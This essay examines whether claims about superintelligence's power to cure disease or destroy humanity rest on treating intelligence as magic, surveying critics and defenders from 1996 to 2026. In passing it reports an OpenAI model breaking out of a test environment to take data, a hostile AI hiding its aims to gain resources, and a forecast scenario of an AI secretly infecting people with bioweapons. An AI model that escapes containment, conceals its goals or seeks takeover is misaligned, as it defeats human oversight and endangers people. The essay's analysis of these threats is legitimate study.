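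Yudkowsky knew that the capability premise supports hopes as well as fears. He wrote in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* that people who underestimate intelligence will underestimate both its good and its bad effects, and he chose the chapter's title for that reason. In a five-minute talk in 2007, he asked whether an AI with nanotechnology would feed the hungry, heal the sick or instantly wipe out the human species. He answered that it probably depends on how the AI is made.

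Yudkowsky also thought that knowing a mind's goal can make the outcome predictable even when its methods aren't. If a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, he wrote, you can't predict a single turn, but you can predict that you'll arrive. That prediction also depends on a working car and open roads. Anyone who doubts that a superintelligence would have the equivalent of these has no reason to predict either extinction or the end of disease from its goals alone.

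### Critics who attack both arguments at once

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, accused both sides of treating superintelligence as magic in a column for Bloomberg, which the Korea Times carried as *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* on 1 October 2026. He wrote that the hopes and the fears share an "unspoken assumption that intelligence is all you need". Under that assumption, you can cure cancer or destroy the world if you are clever enough. He adapted the phrase from "Scale is all you need", which Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute call the mantra of AI.

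Calling the assumption "unspoken" is unfair to Bostrom, who spelled it out in 2003, but Mukunda gives a reason to doubt it. He argues that intelligence needs input and achieves most where feedback is fast and clear. Mathematics provides that kind of feedback, and he accepts that OpenAI's models needed only 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Feedback in cancer research is much slower because living bodies take years to respond to a treatment.

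His historical example is the race to build an aeroplane. Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. Langley's aircraft fell into the Potomac in 1903 because a design that had worked in small models didn't work at full size. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and built a machine that stayed up because its pilot kept correcting it.

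Nearly all of Mukunda's evidence concerns the hope. His main point about the fear is that an advantage in thinking isn't an army, a power grid or a supply chain, and can't build them overnight. That is true, but his own test is less reassuring about some kinds of attack. Hacking has the quick feedback that cancer research lacks, because someone trying to break into a computer often finds out within seconds whether an attempt has worked.

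Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course at Stanford on the social and economic impact of AI, thinks the core of the apocalyptic argument is easy to neutralise. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026), he suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity", which he says makes the argument seem much more plausible. The same AI that could design a deadly virus could also develop a vaccine against it, and perhaps a universal one. AI might also help people deal with asteroids, climate change and mass starvation.

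Kaplan changes the AI's goal but keeps the premise about its capabilities, so his version can't refute the fear. An AI that knows enough to design a universal vaccine also knows a dangerous amount about viruses. Kaplan needs a separate reason to expect that the AI will have the good goal.

Kaplan's reason is that computers have no goals beyond the ones people give them. As evidence, he describes an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and took information from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards and told the model to attempt advanced attacks. The model then finished the task and reported its results. Kaplan finds this reassuring, but Bostrom's paperclip machine also pursues the goal its makers gave it.

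Kaplan also questions the capability premise directly. He compares intelligence to beauty or virtue, which people judge but can't measure, and says that no process of self-improvement can continue forever. A programmer might cut the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but the browser will never fetch the page before you ask for it.

If these points count against the fear, they also count against equally large hopes. Most of Kaplan's own hopes are smaller, so the points don't apply to them. Self-driving vehicles, for example, don't require a superintelligence, and he says they could prevent 80 to 90 percent of the harm from road accidents, which kill more than a million people a year.

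Some fears about AI don't require a superintelligence. Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn't That AI Is Too Smart—It's That It's Stupid* (2026) dismisses the fear of superintelligence as "far too friendly to AI" and says the danger comes from unintelligent systems that make important decisions. In one of its examples, a con man posted all over the internet that he had played for the San Francisco 49ers, so when his victims checked, a search engine's AI confirmed the lie. "Stupid" is a poor description of systems that can solve the Navier–Stokes problem, but an AI with no unusual powers still helped to harm these victims.

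### Does doubt weaken both conclusions equally?

If the capability premise is false, both arguments fail. But many people who make the magic charge think only that the premise is less likely to be true than its supporters believe. How much this lower probability should reduce the fear or the hope depends on how many conditions must hold for the machine to succeed.

Suppose a superintelligence has five independent routes to what it wants, each with a 30 percent chance of working, and any one of them would be enough. The chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so its chance of success is about 83 percent. If it instead must complete all five steps of a plan, each with a 30 percent chance of working, its chance of success is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent.

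Suppose a critic persuades us that each of these chances is really 15 percent. If the machine has five routes and needs only one to work, it still succeeds more than half the time, but if it must complete five steps, its chance of success falls to 1/32 of what it was.

| Chance that each route or step works | Any one of five is enough | All five must work |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, independently | 83% | 0.2% |
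| 15%, independently | 56% | 0.008% |
| 30%, but all five work or fail together | 30% | 30% |

The bottom row is there because the magic charge is a doubt about intelligence in general. If people overrate intelligence, a superintelligence's virus, cyberattack and attempts at persuasion may all fall short for the same reason. In the extreme case, the routes all work or all fail together, so five are no better than one, and doubt about the premise reduces the fear and the hope by the same proportion. The routes are probably neither fully linked nor fully independent, since hacking and virology depend on partly different facts.

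People who fear superintelligence usually think it could cause a catastrophe in many ways. A hostile machine could try several kinds of attack, and its opponents would have to stop every one. Building a bomb is also generally easier than protecting a city from one. A cure for ageing looks more like a series of steps, because researchers have to find out what goes wrong in the body, develop a treatment, show that it is safe and manufacture enough for everyone.

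Critics can describe it the other way round. For humanity to die out, someone has to build the machine, it has to have the wrong goals, people have to fail to stop it, and whatever it uses to kill people has to reach everyone, including submarine crews and people on remote islands. But the benefits are partly independent of one another. A machine that can't cure Alzheimer's might still cure malaria, and there may be several ways to treat the same cancer. Finding only half of the hoped-for cures would still be wonderful, while a plague that killed half of humanity, though horrific, would not be extinction.

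Both descriptions are reasonable, because a series of steps can include some that a machine could complete in several ways. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a superintelligence has dangerous goals, and that if it does, it has the five independent routes from before. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.3 × 0.83, or about 25 percent. Halving the chance that each route works lowers this to about 17 percent, while halving the chance of dangerous goals lowers it to about 12 percent. These figures are invented, but someone who believed them should worry more about the machine's goals than about whether people overrate intelligence.

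### Permission, opposition and the size of the claim

Doubts about how quickly a superintelligence could carry out its plans weaken the fear more than the hope. A friendly superintelligence can ask for help, so if its treatment for Alzheimer's needs a ten-year trial, hospitals can run one. People will die because of the delay, but it won't prevent the cure. If a hostile superintelligence's plan takes ten years, people have ten years to discover it and switch the machine off.

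This difference shrinks if people can't tell which kind of machine they have. A hostile AI that hides its aims, as in Bostrom's 2014 scenario, would get the same laboratories and electricity as a friendly one. Companies are already eager to provide such things. Mukunda reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone expect to make about $760 billion in capital investments in 2026. Wang also warned against a "handover" of society to AI, which could give a hostile machine power without a fight. A friendly machine could also meet opposition from regulators or patients who don't trust it.

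The fear, on the other hand, needs a weaker claim about capability than the hope does. It needs only version 4 of the capability premise, that a superintelligence could do enough to defeat humanity. The hope of ending all disease and ageing needs something close to version 2, that a superintelligence could do anything physics allows, and also needs version 3 if people alive today are to benefit. Curing ageing might be much harder than defeating people, because it requires repairing whatever goes wrong in the body, while defeating people only requires outdoing them.

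An exchange on LessWrong illustrates this. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* disputes Yudkowsky's view that the brain is an inefficient mess, and its author has argued elsewhere that the brain's slowness is probably efficient for the energy it uses. If so, there is less room to improve on the brain's design than Yudkowsky expects. A commenter replied that a superintelligence could just build a brain the size of a factory and then outcompete or destroy humanity quite easily.

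If the commenter is right, critics could be correct about the limits of intelligence and still be in danger. But the reply depends on someone giving the machine control of the factory. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, deny that intelligence brings that sort of power.

It is also safer to overestimate an AI's power when guarding against harm than when counting on benefits. Yudkowsky advised people who design AI to assume that it will have absolute power, because a design that would hurt people if the AI had magic is a bad design anyway. Engineers similarly make a bridge stronger than it should ever need to be. But a government that closed its cancer laboratories because it expected a superintelligence to cure cancer soon would be in serious trouble if the cure didn't arrive.

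Assuming the worst has little downside when it only makes a design safer, but it can have a large one when it guides policy. Kaplan objects that a ban on superintelligence might also prevent people from building the systems that would have produced the vaccines.

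## Does the word "intelligence" explain anything?

Mukunda and Kaplan think people exaggerate when they say a superintelligence could cure cancer or destroy the world. Other critics think the claim is too empty to be an exaggeration, because the people who make it don't explain how a superintelligence would do these things.

### Replacing "intelligence" with "magic"

In his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*, Yudkowsky complained about people who say that the mind "emerges" from brain cells and believe they have explained it. He suggested deleting the word from the sentence, or replacing it with "magic", and checking whether the sentence had become any less informative. In *The Futility of Intelligence* (2012), Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, applied the test to "intelligence", a favourite word of Yudkowsky's. He kept much of the original essay's wording but replaced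 "emergence" with "intelligence".

One of Kruel's examples is the prediction that an AI will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and so take over the world. He saw no difference between that and predicting, without mentioning intelligence, that an AI will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology. He also replaced "intelligence" with "magic" in a sentence about an AI whose superior intelligence soon gives it vastly superhuman abilities. He called intelligence "the junk food of curiosity" and thought readers learned equally little from both versions of the sentence.

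Kruel had no objection to saying that a machine thinks, as long as the speaker also names a procedure. His example was quicksort, a method for putting a list in order. The computer picks one item, moves everything smaller in front of it and everything larger behind it, then does the same within each part. If you know that a computer used quicksort, you can work out roughly how much longer it will need for a list twice as long, which you couldn't do if you knew only that it sorted the list intelligently.

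A follow-up, *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, compared the word "intelligence" to a placeholder used by the writers of Star Trek. Ron Moore, a former writer on the show, said they typed "tech" into the script whenever they needed to resolve a plot, and consultants filled in the rest.

### General Lee and the lucky generals

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who then wrote on LessWrong as Yvain, replied to Kruel that "the cheetah won because it was fast" is a perfectly good explanation, since the cheetah might instead have won because it had a head start. Similarly, anyone who says that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent is denying that he won through luck, larger numbers or better weapons. We could also explain Lee's intelligence by the connections in his brain, but Alexander didn't think we had to, just as nobody explains the First World War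 by starting with the electrons in an assassin's head.

Another commenter found a gap in the deletion test. It works on the nanotechnology sentence because that sentence already names the AI's method. Suppose the prediction is instead that the AI will use its intelligence to take over the world by doing something none of us can foresee. An AI could do countless unforeseeable things, and hardly any would let it take over the world. Something has to pick out the few that would, and the commenter thought we need a name for it.

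The longest reply partly supported Kruel. Its writer agreed that we can count soldiers and measure rates of fire, but asked how anyone would tell a clever general from a lucky one. One in sixteen generals of ordinary ability would win four evenly matched battles in a row by chance, and any of them might conclude that he is a genius.

Alexander replied that if skill and luck were equally likely to begin with, he would be 93 percent sure of skill. The commenter asked how common this kind of skill was supposed to be, and the answer makes a large difference. If 16 of 1,600 generals are geniuses who always win, and the rest have an even chance in each battle, then all 16 geniuses and about 99 of the others will win four in a row. A general with four straight wins has only a 14 percent chance of being a genius. After ten, the chance is about 91 percent.

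Chess players have solved this problem by playing many games. A player's Elo rating goes up or down after each one, depending on the result and the opponent's strength. Someone rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent, counting a draw as half a win. The rating doesn't describe how anyone plays, but people can still use it to make testable predictions. Kruel was therefore too hard on words that name an ability without explaining it. But an Elo rating is based on a record of games and applies only to chess, and no superintelligence has a record in anything.

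Alexander extended the idea beyond chess by noting that a dog would also be terrible at commanding an army, mathematics, politics and cooking. People didn't evolve one mental organ for chess and another for submarine warfare, he argued, so whatever makes us better than dogs at both must be fairly general. He expected the same thing to make some future mind better than us. Kruel answered that an AI might be faster and less biased than people, but that the difference wouldn't resemble the one between people and dogs.

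The commenter who had asked about lucky generals had another reason for doubt. Researchers have used computers to prove that draughts (checkers) is a draw if both sides play perfectly, so a person who could look up the right moves could at least draw against any opponent, however intelligent. The commenter suggested that much of life may be like this, with a fairly simple best strategy that the brightest people already come close to. That seems implausible for medicine, given how many diseases we can't cure, but it may be true of other tasks. Calling a mind more intelligent doesn't tell us how much room for improvement a task has.

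### Definitions that measure success

Kruel quoted the complaint that there are nearly as many definitions of intelligence as there are experts. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy definitions, and a commenter on Kruel's post pointed out that they had also proposed a formal one.

Legg and Hutter published it in 2007. They wanted to measure how well an agent achieves goals in a wide range of environments, where an environment can be anything from a coin-guessing game to a simulated world, and gives the agent rewards. Their formula is

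Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, scaled to be at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards over all environments that a computer could produce, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

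Suppose there are only two environments, a simple one that a 3-bit program can describe and a complicated one that needs 6 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. An agent that earns 0.6 in the simple environment and nothing in the complicated one has an intelligence of 0.075. An agent that earns 0.4 in the simple one and a perfect 1 in the complicated one gets 0.05 + 0.016, or about 0.066. The formula ranks the first agent higher even though it is useless in the complicated environment. Nobody can calculate the real sum, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment.

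Yudkowsky proposed a simpler measure in 2008, called optimization power. To calculate it, you list all the possible outcomes, count those the agent likes at least as much as the one it brought about, and divide by the total. The agent's optimization power in bits is the number of times you would have to halve the whole list to get down to that fraction. An agent that reaches the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes has exerted 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This puts a number on the ability the commenter wanted a name for, which is finding the few plans that work among the many that don't.

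Suppose a lock has ten switches, each of which can be up or down, and only one of the 1,024 possible settings opens it. One thief has watched the owner set the switches, another can feel a faint click when a switch is right, and a third tries every setting until the lock opens. All three exert 10 bits of optimization power. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence, which divides this power by the resources used, would give a lower score to the thief who spent all night trying settings, but the scores wouldn't show how the other two opened the lock.

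Both measures are measures of success, so under either of them "a more intelligent machine would be better at achieving its goals" is true by definition, like "the fastest runner will finish first." The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more or less accepted this in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, its reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Davis thought Bostrom assumed that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. MIRI answered that this overstates Bostrom's view, and that the claim is trivial anyway if "intelligence" is just a name for a certain kind of power.

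The same reply contains a better answer to Kruel, an argument that doesn't use the word "intelligence", so his test would delete nothing from it. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that people could build systems that program better than we do, and that those systems could build even better ones. If programming ability tends to rise together with various kinds of reasoning, those will improve too. A machine that gets much better at programming might not get much better at, say, finding drugs, but people can disagree about that as a clear factual question.

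Chollet, whose 2017 essay argued against an intelligence explosion, has since defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how well a system picks up new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* counts this among the serious attempts to define the word, with assumptions that a reader can examine. The definition doesn't reduce intelligence to success, since a program trained on a million games of chess may easily beat a child who learned the rules yesterday and still be less intelligent than the child. Under this definition, nobody can infer that a machine is powerful from the fact that it is intelligent, so anyone who claims that it is powerful has to show it separately.

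### One quantity or many?

In a 2011 blog post, *The Betterness Explosion*, Robin Hanson imagined someone who discovers a theory of betterness and uses it to become better at everything, including at theories of betterness. After a few rounds, this person has better health, better jokes and a better business, and is on the way to taking over the world. The story is silly because "better" covers countless unrelated improvements, and there is no reason to think a single theory lies behind them. Hanson suspected that "intelligence" covers many mental skills in much the same way.

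Pinker, a psychologist, made a similar argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He describes intelligence as a collection of gadgets, each containing knowledge of how to pursue a particular goal, and thinks it is a mistake to see it as "a boundless continuum of potency". People have gadgets for finding food, charming a mate and bringing up children, and computers have others for simulating the climate or sorting millions of accounts. Because the problems and the knowledge differ, he considers it nonsensical to ask when an AI will exceed the human level. Kelly had reached the same conclusion from his claim that intelligence has many dimensions.

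In 2011, the computer scientist Nick Szabo argued that even if someone built a general intelligence, specialised machines would soundly beat it in the marketplace, because a tool made for one job usually beats one made for every job. The record of language models counts against this prediction. In translation and programming, general-purpose models have displaced many programs that did only one thing, although specialised programs are still the strongest chess players.

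Bostrom's argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. As MIRI noted, he wrote that one could describe a mind by a profile of abilities, and that he treated intelligence as one number in his equations only to keep them simple. Different abilities can also behave like a single quantity. We add up a person's house, shares and savings as "wealth", though they have little in common, because the owner can exchange one for another. Similarly, if an AI could turn skill at programming into skill at chemistry, it would make sense to talk about its overall intelligence. Hanson's doubt then becomes a doubt about how well an AI could convert one skill into another, which might vary greatly between skills.

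People who run AI companies sometimes make a stronger claim. Sam Altman has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources would add the same amount of intelligence. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that this makes sense only if intelligence can be measured on a scale where equal steps are equal amounts, and that nobody has shown that it can. Geologists, for example, rank the hardness of minerals from 1 to 10 by which ones scratch which. Diamond is 10, corundum is 9 and topaz is 8, but the difference in hardness between diamond and corundum is several times that between corundum and topaz. The ranking is sound, but it can't be used for this sort of arithmetic. The objection therefore counts against Altman's formula, but not against the plainer claim that one mind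 is more intelligent than another.

### The no-free-lunch argument

In his 2017 essay, Chollet used the no-free-lunch theorem as a more mathematical reason to doubt that intelligence can be general. The theorem states that no problem-solving method does better than chance on average across all possible problems.

For example, suppose you flip a coin three times and all eight possible sequences are equally likely. You see the first two flips and have to guess the third. If your rule is to guess that the coin will repeat its last result, you'll be right for HHH, THH, HTT and TTT and wrong for the other four. The opposite rule, guessing that the coin will switch, is right for those other four. Every rule is right half the time, because heads and tails are equally likely to come next whatever the first two flips were.

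Chollet concluded that an intelligent system is always specialised. Humans and octopuses are each good at being what they are, but a human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

Yudkowsky's answer, in MIRI's reply, was that we don't live in a world where every sequence is equally likely. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, a method for predicting a coin that might be biased to any degree. The rule amounts to adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record and then using the proportions. After M heads and N tails, the probability of another head is

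(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any flips, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it gives 5/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about 67 percent. After a thousand heads in a row, it gives 1001/1002, whereas someone who assumed that all sequences were equally likely would still give 1/2.

Suppose a coin comes up heads 73 percent of the time. A person who follows the rule will soon guess heads every time and get about 730 of 1,000 guesses right, nearly as many as if they had known the bias from the start. If the coin is biased towards tails, they will soon guess tails instead. With a fair coin they will get about 500 right, and nobody could expect to do better. They would do worse than chance only if the coin kept reversing whatever pattern it had shown so far, which real coins don't do.

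Laplace's rule ignores the order of the flips. If they go HTTHTTHTT, it will settle on a one-third chance of heads each time, though a person would see the pattern and predict every flip. So Yudkowsky ranked predictors by the range of patterns they can learn. A rule that always gives 73 percent ranks lowest, followed by Laplace's rule and then a human being. He put Solomonoff induction at the top, an ideal method that no real computer could run. It considers every pattern a computer could produce and favours those with short programs, much as Legg and Hutter's formula does.

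Yudkowsky suggested giving people a console for controlling an octopus-shaped robot. He expected them to learn to operate it, as people have learned to fly aeroplanes, even if the part of the brain that controls our own limbs could never do so.

I think the mathematics here is on Yudkowsky's side.

The theorem is true, but it averages over worlds where the past is no guide to the future, and no mind has to live in such a world. His ranking also meets Kruel's demand for a procedure, since anyone can work out in advance which coins Laplace's rule will predict well and which it won't. But the ranking covers only predicting sequences, and nobody can build the one method it puts above people, so we can't use the ranking to judge how far a machine that someone could build would surpass us at anything else.

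### Pinker and Alexander in 2026

Fourteen years after he defended General Lee's intelligence, Scott Alexander returned to the argument, this time with Steven Pinker. On 20 September 2026, Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's posts about AI, challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and set out his arguments in writing instead.

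One of Steven Pinker's objections is that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power. He says they extend a line from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and end with a superintelligence that knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

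Alexander replied that he needed nothing so philosophical. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that they will eventually surpass people. He added that Pinker had been doubting further progress since 2019. In 2022 the two had taken part in a long discussion of GPT-3, which couldn't reliably count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Aaronson (2022) recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker's side was more impressed by the model's blunders and Alexander's by its abilities. GPT-4 could count the trophies, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

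Pinker has conceded part of this by admitting that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染"AI 末日"无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his September letter.

Alexander also had evidence that intelligence behaves like one quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise with a single number called *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds, and Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found one in language models. A single score for each model accounts for about 80 percent of the differences between models on tests of grammar, trivia and programming.

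This result is a real problem for the gadget theory. Even MIRI, an ally of Alexander's, had seen no obvious reason to expect a number as informative as *g* for AI when it replied to Davis. But a common factor can have a mundane explanation. Among children aged four to sixteen, shoe size, vocabulary and arithmetic all rise together, and a single number would predict all three quite well. That number would mostly measure age. Bigger feet don't help with arithmetic, and vocabulary keeps growing after feet stop. Newer language models are generally larger and trained on more data than older ones, so their abilities could also have risen together for years without being one ability, and could stop rising at different times.

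Alexander can accept this and still say that the companies will keep using the recipe that has improved everything so far. He agrees that today's AI is better than people at some things and worse at others, but he expects continued progress to raise even its weakest abilities above ours. That is a reasonable forecast about anything the recipe improves. The test scores are weaker evidence about untested skills, and they don't bear on Pinker's point about observation and experiment, because a model can do well on a trivia test using facts that people discovered.

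Alexander ended this part of his case by arguing that words like "big" and "intelligent" can be vague in close cases and still be clear in extreme ones. He cited a 2017 mock paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues set out to prove that machines could never be larger than humans. They argued that it is naive to call anything bigger than a person because size has many dimensions, since a snake, for example, is long but not tall. But a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person, however many dimensions size has.

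The joke is a good reply to anyone who thinks "smarter than humans" has no meaning, but it doesn't help with Kruel's question. We know what a cruise ship can do because engineers can describe its engines and hull, and very little of that follows from its size.

Pinker (2026) responded at much greater length in November. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* opens with a passage from "AI 2027", a forecast Alexander helped write. In one of the forecast's endings, a superintelligent AI covers the prairies with factories, secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, sets them off with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Hollis Robbins (2026) then judged the exchange in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins asked Alexander "Smarter at what?" and gave Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism rather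 than an elixir.

The passage Pinker chose passes Kruel's test rather well. If you deleted "superintelligent", the factories, the infection, the spray and the drones would still be there. But the details also give critics more to attack. A biologist can ask, for example, whether it is possible to design a pathogen that spreads quietly through whole cities and kills only on command. Writers who leave out the method avoid that kind of mistake, but they also give readers no reason to believe them.

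### Can anyone test a claim about magic?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the trouble with leaving out the method in his 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. One of the sins is "imagining magic". Brooks pictures a time traveller showing Isaac Newton an iPhone that lights up, plays music and displays a page of Newton's own book. Newton could not explain any of this from what he knew, nor could he say what the phone can't do. He might not guess that it needs recharging, and since he spent years on alchemy, he might ask whether it could turn lead into gold.

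Brooks warns that people who talk about a technology far beyond today's are in Newton's position. If they can't state its limits, nobody can show that it would fail at anything, and he regards an argument that nobody can refute as a matter of faith.

Part of the answer is that not knowing a thing's limits is different from believing that it has none. Newton would be as wrong to deny that the phone could play music as to assume that it could make gold. Yudkowsky does name some limits in his writing on strong uncontainability, such as those in tic-tac-toe and the chemistry of lead, but these are easy cases because people already understand them thoroughly. Brooks's objection still has force in biology and persuasion, where we know much less about what is possible.

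A better answer is to break the claim into specific predictions that could turn out wrong. A commenter on Kruel's post recommended writing predictions down and comparing them with events, because fulfilling a detailed prediction takes far more luck than explaining a success afterwards. "A superintelligence would cure Alzheimer's" can't be proved wrong, because it has no deadline or budget. Researchers could quite soon test a narrower claim, such as "This model can tell from laboratory data which Alzheimer's drugs will work in patients." They could give the model the data on fifty drugs whose trials ended after its training did, and count how often it was right.

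## Is the belief a religion, or flattery of clever people?

Some critics care more about why people believe in superintelligence than about testing what it could do. They say the belief is structured like a religion, with an all-powerful being, a judgement and a salvation, and that people hold it because it comforts them, flatters them or earns them money. Often they add, or let readers infer, that the belief is therefore false. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and the critics have far more evidence that the belief resembles a religion than that it is false.

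### "Singularity-worship" in 1996

The comparison to religion is older than the rationalist community. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), an Observer cover story, introduced British readers to the Extropians as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". The Extropians made the same comparison as a joke. In November 1996, Crosby sent their mailing list *A Protestation of Faith*, a mock creed that professed belief in "the Singularity Allmighty" and ended with an Amen.

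A few days later the list argued about it in earnest, in a thread called "Singularity-worship". Members attacked, among other remarks, Yudkowsky's attempt to cut short a discussion of reviving frozen bodies by saying that after the singularity all costs would be "effectively zero". A critic answered that there was no heaven and would be no singularity, and that a good future would take hard work. List members complained that the idea of a singularity could easily lead to cultishness and passivity.

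Yudkowsky replied that he wanted people to create smarter minds as soon as possible, and asked how anyone could infer inactivity from that. He divided problems into those that people must solve before the singularity, such as AI and nanotechnology, and those they could leave to the smarter minds, which would solve them "in seconds". This is a fair answer to the charge of idleness, but it doesn't answer the charge of magic, because he gave no reason to think that every problem he put off would be easy.

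He said that his belief came from experience and not from "the tradition of the Apocalypse". He kept finding things he had missed in Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and concluded that the work of a smarter mind is almost impossible to understand. His own abilities also came and went. During a bad spell he spent days on a program that kept crashing, and after he recovered he fixed it in about fifteen minutes. He told the list to imagine that difference magnified a few hundred times.

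Sullivan answered with an example from the same book. Hofstadter describes two programming languages: BlooP, in which every loop has a limit set in advance, and FlooP, in which a loop can run for as long as it needs to. FlooP can compute things that BlooP can't. As far as anyone knows, there can't be a third language, GlooP, that surpasses FlooP in the same way, because FlooP can already compute everything that any computer can. Sullivan thought Yudkowsky might be like a BlooP that admires FlooP and wrongly infers that GlooP is possible. He accepted only that future minds could be vastly better than we are at inventing things.

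Yudkowsky had also told the list that if he said someone was wrong, they almost certainly were. He defended this with Sturgeon's law, that 90 percent of everything is rubbish, which gave him a 10 percent chance of being right and everyone else a 90 percent chance of being wrong. He added that a single flaw destroys an argument in which every step depends on the others, but this rule and Sturgeon's law apply equally well to his own argument.

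Yudkowsky was more conciliatory the next day. He wrote that the doubters' confidence looked to him like "pure faith", but that he now understood his own statements had sounded like that too. He explained why he had said that superhuman minds, or Powers, would be ethical. We pursue most goals for the sake of other goals, as when we cross a room to get a tissue. A mind that questioned all its goals would look for one that justified itself, which he called the Meaning of Life and compared to the First Cause. He argued that the Powers would know if human lives had objective meaning, and that if they had none, he didn't care, ethically speaking, whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms. He asked whether this was "sufficiently atheist". Later that month Hara Ra, another member of the list, observed that the thread became theology if you replaced "Powers" with "God".

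That was a good criticism, since the First Cause is a traditional argument for the existence of God. But it applied only to Yudkowsky's goal premise, which he later gave up, and not to the capability premise.

### How close is the resemblance?

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world with popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and found the same story in both.

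| | Ancient apocalyptic writings | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil forces make good people suffer | The body limits what people can learn, and then dies |
| What will soon end it | God | The evolution of technology |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | Cyberspace |
| What people become | Angels in all but name, with glorified bodies | Minds that have moved into machines |
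| The dead | God raises them | Computers simulate them |

Geraci's evidence for the resemblance is strong because it comes from the books themselves. Kurzweil even called his work a "spiritual quest". To show that religion also influenced the authors, Geraci turned to Japan, where Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when a factory installed its first robots, and where he found a different story about what robots are for. If the story of salvation came from the technology alone, it should be equally popular in Japan and the West. The difference is some evidence that Western authors took the story from their own culture, although a comparison of two cultures can't prove much.

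He did not conclude that the predictions are false. He thought they mattered "whether or not they are plausible", because they had begun to affect what governments and companies paid for. For example, Congress had invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a bill to fund nanotechnology. More than 1,200 people had applied for the 40 places on the first graduate programme at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found.

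The machine itself also resembles a god. In *Blessed by the algorithm*, the anthropologist Beth Singler (2020) discusses Randall Reed's comparison of superintelligence with God, based on the traditional attributes of unlimited power, unlimited knowledge and presence everywhere. Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, lists more attributes but says a superintelligence "cannot possess" unlimited power, since it could not, for instance, create matter. He worries that people will treat it as infallible anyway, just as nobody checks a pocket calculator's multiplication.

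The claim of unlimited power is part of version 1 of the capability premise (that a superintelligence could do anything imaginable), which hardly any of the accused writers still hold. The salvation story also fits hopes about AI much better than fears about it. In the Book of Revelation the faithful are saved, but in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the people who foresaw the disaster die with everyone else.

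Singler's own material shows that religious language is little evidence of whether a thing is real. She collected 181 tweets in which people said they were, or wished others to be, "blessed by the algorithm". One quoted a Lyft driver who had had a good day. The driver didn't know how Lyft's software assigned passengers, and talked about it as people talk about providence. But the software exists and affects how much drivers earn.

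Reed made a similar point about superintelligence, which he thought might really gain godlike power. Singler answered that Reed had missed how far such scenarios are products of an apocalyptic culture. That may explain why people imagined them, but we can't tell from it whether Reed is right.

### Comfort, flattery and money

Mitch Kapor, a co-founder of the software company Lotus, called Kurzweil's singularity "intelligent design for the IQ 140 people". Intelligent design is the doctrine that living things are too complex to have evolved without a designer, and its critics regard it as religion presented as science. Kapor thought a "religious impulse" drove Kurzweil's forecasts, and Kurzweil's charts of rising curves did not change his mind.

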